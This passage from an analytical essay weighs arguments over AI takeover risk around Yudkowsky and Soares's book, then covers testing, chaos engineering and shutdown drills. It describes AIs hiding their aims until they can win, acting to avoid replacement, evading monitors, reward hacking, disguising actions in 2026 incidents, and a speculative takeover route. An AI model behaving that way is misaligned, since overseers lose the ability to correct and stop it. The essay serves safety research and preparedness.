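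William MacAskill, a philosopher who reviewed the book critically, asks how anyone can be so sure of that. He was replying to MIRI's Rob Bensinger in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He points out that future research will include work by AIs about as capable as people, and that developers may gain extra time by keeping untrustworthy AIs under control or making deals with them. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and favours pursuing many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow development. Another commenter asked in return why anyone should be confident that the work will be enough.

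Each side wants the other to carry the burden of proof, and who should carry it depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to fund safety research needs to show only that the research might help, not that it will suffice. Yudkowsky and Soares would need a very strong argument to show that nothing short of a halt makes much difference. A company deciding whether to run an AI that could take over, like the reactor engineers, has to show that the test is safe. MacAskill's range would not meet that standard. Even a 1% chance of a takeover that killed everyone would mean an expected loss of about 80 million lives.

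### Whether anyone would be left to correct the mistake

In Yudkowsky's standard example of a fatal failure, an AI gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the results. The mixture builds microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what a far more intelligent system could do, but it relies on technology that nobody has built.

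The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose review Mowshowitz quotes at length, thinks an AI might win a conflict with humanity but would not be certain to. He also objects that the book's story depends on many unlikely steps. If a plan has five steps and each works half the time, the whole plan works only about 3% of the time.

Mowshowitz replies that the AI in the book tries several routes and expects some to fail, so it doesn't depend on a single chain. Ten independent plans with a 3% chance each would give it about a 27% chance that at least one works. The plans would not really be independent, because each failure would make the next attempt harder unless people failed to notice or act. Mowshowitz's stronger reply is that Marcus agrees such an AI would have a large chance of winning, which alone is a good reason not to build it.

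Jakub Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare in December 2025, counts this among three questions the book leaves unsettled. The others are how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question matters most for rehearsal, because people could learn from a long series of smaller disasters.

### Whether smaller failures would come first

An alignment researcher makes the fullest version of this objection in a 2025 online discussion, *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI systems already do short programming tasks, and they will go on to do the work of an intern, then of a senior employee, and perhaps later to run whole organisations. For the first serious failure to be the fatal one, every generation would have to hide its real aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. It would also be strange for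 one model to wait so that a later model could take over. The researcher expects failures that grow in size but fears that people will explain them away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, similarly argued that people will get more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes both her and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who thinks the book implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't.

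The book's defenders deny that its argument depends on a sudden jump in ability. Harms says that such a runaway leap, called "foom" in this debate, is not a key part of it. Mowshowitz agrees that there will be plenty of warnings, and thinks people are already ignoring them. In his view, even what people now call slow progress is fast enough to leave effectively one attempt.

Other participants in the online discussion point out that the failures people see come from AIs that chose a bad moment to act, or didn't choose one at all. An AI that understood its position would do nothing suspicious until it expected to win. Developers could improve their monitoring after each attempt they caught, but the last and hardest test of that monitoring would come from an AI that could take over. An AI with only a 10% chance of success might still try if it expected its developers to replace it soon. That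 would be a useful warning, but people would still face the more capable AI afterwards.

The breaches of 2026 support the researcher's forecast, including its pessimistic part, because OpenAI had warnings before the serious attack and kept testing. But its agents were mostly trying to do well on a test and were not very careful about hiding what they did, so their behaviour is weak evidence about an AI with a reason to wait and the ability to do so.

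### What a weaker system can teach

Yudkowsky considered something very like chaos engineering in his 2022 list. If researchers can foresee which problems will appear in highly capable AI, they could deliberately cause those problems earlier and study them. For this to work, he says, researchers have to foresee every dangerous problem and produce each one in a weaker system, and their solutions have to keep working in the stronger one. He thinks that doing all this "sounds possibly kinda hard".

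Researchers try to meet these conditions by training models to misbehave. These models can't show that the list of problems is complete, and the evidence that remedies also work on larger models comes from failures with obvious symptoms.

Yudkowsky also roughly estimates how many problems would appear too late. He assumes that AI changing its outward behaviour to deceive its developers would arise about midway through the sequence of problems, so half would first appear after it. As he says, this is a guess from ignorance, with no particular reason to put deception in the middle. The agents that disguised some of their actions in 2026 suggest that simple forms of deception arrive well before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so researchers can study deception now. But if he is right about the midpoint, many problems have yet to appear.

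The main reason to expect strong AI systems to behave differently from weak ones is that they have options weak ones lack. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, compares the problem to testing whether a colleague would make a safe dictator by putting him in mock charge of a town. He might behave well because the townspeople are watching and can throw him out. If he commanded an army, he would have options he didn't have during the test.

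Researchers could instead try to convince an AI that it has a chance to seize power when it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if an AI falls for this, it isn't the AI that people need to worry about. An AI that has been told about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built a weapon and knows it works. Newer models are better at recognizing when they are being tested, which makes Yudkowsky and Soares's point more persuasive.

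Researchers could avoid relying on an AI's behaviour in tests if they understood its internal workings well enough to predict what it would do with a real opportunity to cause harm. But that prediction would depend on a theory nobody had tested under those conditions. The theory would also have to hold as the AI became more capable, or as it built successors that worked differently inside.

One objection is that a difference in conditions doesn't always matter. A participant in the 2025 discussion notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The alignment researcher adds that nobody would jump from today's models straight to one that could take over. Developers would study how their methods performed on each generation and apply what they learned to the next, so they would notice if a method got worse with scale. The researcher finds it hard to believe that a method could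 work one day and fail completely after 16 more hours of training, even on 200,000 processors.

Someone else replied that methods that work at small scale often work less well than expected at large scale. For example, a model may improve at first, then start reward hacking as training continues. The reactor tests give some support to both sides, since milder tests predicted the final result well at EBR-II and badly at BORAX-I.

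### What gradual progress would change

Some invented numbers may help to locate the disagreement. Suppose researchers run 3,000 tests of a confined AI and it never does serious harm. Statistically, they can be 95% confident that it would do so less than about once in 1,000 such situations. Let d be the chance that the AI behaves differently when it could really take over, and f the chance of disaster if it does. The risk on the critical try is then at most about

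(1 − d) × 0.001 + d × f

If d is 10% and f is 50%, the risk is 5.1%. Running ten times as many tests would lower it only to 5.0%, because tests of the confined AI do not reduce d.

Suppose developers reach the dangerous AI in ten steps, each with about a 1% chance of introducing the change. If the change is visible whenever it happens in the first nine steps, and people fix it, only the last step's 1% chance remains, and the risk falls to about 0.6%. But if the AI hides the change until it can win, people see nothing to fix in the first nine steps, and the risk stays at about 5%.

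Gradual progress can help a great deal, but only with flaws that become visible while people can still survive them. Continuity alone therefore doesn't establish Collier's conclusion. Yudkowsky's pessimism doesn't follow from the existence of a last step either, since nine good opportunities to find a flaw are worth having. The most important question is how many dangerous flaws would stay hidden, and neither side has a good way to measure that.

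Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's physics to illustrate how a hidden flaw can survive a large amount of testing. The theory made excellent predictions for two centuries, and the only signs of trouble were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yet anyone who had used it to send cargo between the stars at close to the speed of light would have failed. To prevent that, a regulator would have had to refuse permission because of Mercury, despite extensive evidence that the theory worked. The example is fair, but Newton's physics also works very well for almost everything people do with it. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that an AI takeover is more like the interstellar journey than an ordinary one.

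### Engineers avoid fatal experiments too

Chaos engineers, like AI researchers, don't knowingly cause catastrophes. Netflix's Monocle runs only experiments that the system is expected to pass, and Google lets teams leave out a service they already know would fail. When engineers know about a fatal weakness, they fix it before testing. By this reasoning, AI researchers can benefit from the method without setting off a takeover, just as Netflix can without causing a nationwide outage.

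Developers can run useful experiments, such as testing a monitor with a harmless imitation of sabotage or asking a weak model to try to leave its sandbox. They should expect these safeguards to hold and would learn something if either failed.

The method works for Netflix, though, because being wrong costs so little. Let H be the harm that an experiment does when it exposes a weakness, L the harm of the accident that the weakness could cause later, and r the chance that this accident would ever happen. Finding and fixing the weakness saves, on average,

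rL − H

An experiment that stops 1% of viewers from watching for five minutes does about 1/1,200 of the harm of an hour-long outage for everyone. Leaving aside the cost of the engineers' time, it is worth doing even if the outage has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever happening. But if an experiment with a full-strength AI revealed a weakness by letting the AI take over, it would do as much harm as the disaster it was meant to prevent. The experiment could at best break even, and nobody would be left to fix the weakness.

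Researchers can reduce H by using a weaker model or a closed environment, but they then have to assume the weakness would look the same at full strength. Even with engineers' caution, developers therefore still have to predict how the AI would behave. Monocle can classify a call as safe using records of the fallback working, and an engineer can correct the record when it is wrong. A developer judging whether a very capable AI would misuse a real chance to gain power has no such records and may not be able to correct a mistake.

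Some machines do work the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares mention space probes, whose designers can't repair them after launch, and credit their successes to robust tools and strong theories. EBR-II's engineers could calculate how many degrees of warming would shut the reactor down, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for an AI's aims. Even forecasts of AI ability, which should be easier, often fail. For example, AISI wrongly expected its hardest simulated network to last through 2026.

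The 2025 discussion includes two suggested standards for better evidence. One participant wanted models to score close to zero failures on present safety tests, at least on tasks they can otherwise do well, before developers make them more capable. The other standard was a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by present standards. Another participant warned that a lower failure rate could look like progress while the underlying problem remained. Both standards would be more convincing if researchers wrote down their predictions before each test, as the EBR-II engineers did, and published how often they were wrong.

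### Practising the response

A developer can rehearse its own response without a dangerous AI. Most of what it would need to do in an emergency involves ordinary computers and people, so it can practise on a harmless model:

| Step | Possible drill | What to measure | What the drill leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down | Order staff to stop every copy of a harmless model | Time until the last copy stops, and copies missed | A model that resists or hides copies |
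| Return to an earlier model | Move a few users to the old version, then more | Failed tasks and time taken | A flaw that both versions share |
| Revoke access | Cancel every key and password an agent could have read | Keys that still work afterwards | Access that the agent created for itself |
| Alert other people | Report a simulated escape outside office hours | Time to reach someone who can act | Whether that person would believe a real report |

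The incidents of July 2026 tested some of these steps without warning, and OpenAI at first missed one version of the model it was shutting down. Organisers could look for this weakness in advance by starting harmless copies in places the response team doesn't know about. If the team finds 18 out of 20, it has missed 10%, although with so few copies the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

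Even a very good search may not be enough, because one surviving copy could continue the attack. If staff have a 98% chance of finding each of 50 copies, and the chances are independent, they will find all 50 only about 36% of the time. A developer would do better to keep a register that automatically records where every copy runs, and to refuse to start any copy that isn't listed. The drill would then test the register as well as the search.

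Like failover to a backup server, returning to an earlier model can stop working without anyone noticing. The old model may depend on tools that have since changed, or too few computers may still be set aside to run it. If something breaks this fallback twice a year on average, a developer that tests it once a year will be without it 57% of the time, by the formula for hidden faults in a backup. Monthly tests reduce that to about 8%. The old model may also have the same flaw as the new one if both were trained on the same data, just as redundant servers can fail together.

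Shutting down a model can itself do harm when many people rely on it. The alignment researcher in the 2025 discussion expects AI models to become deeply integrated into infrastructure. If hospitals or power companies used one, stopping it suddenly might be dangerous, and managers who had never tried shutting it down might hesitate in an emergency. They could begin as Meta did with its data centres, by switching off a small part and finding out what depended on it.

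Alerting people involves several organisations, so no company can fully rehearse it alone. In July 2026 Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence, and days passed before OpenAI connected them. A joint drill could divide the evidence in the same way and measure how long the companies take to find each other. It could also check whether a government office knows whom to call at a developer, and whether that person has the authority to order a shutdown.

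Discussion exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis, are the cheapest way to practise such decisions. Mowshowitz mentions one based on AI 2027, a published scenario about rapid progress in AI. He thinks the exercise shows that several developers with similarly powerful AIs are more dangerous than one, because each has less room for error and fewer resources for safety. An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to stop a model, but it can't test whether the stop command works or whether the players' assumptions about AI are true.

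How much these rehearsals would help against a misaligned AI depends on whether smaller failures come before a catastrophic one. In Yudkowsky's example everyone dies at once, so there is no response to practise. Mowshowitz also doubts that people would switch off the data centres at the first sign of trouble, and expects a superintelligent AI to predict their response and plan around it. If smaller failures do come first, a developer that can stop a model within minutes limits the damage and keeps more of the evidence. It is also more likely to learn from the failure, provided that it doesn't treat a successful shutdown as proof that the next model will be as easy to stop.
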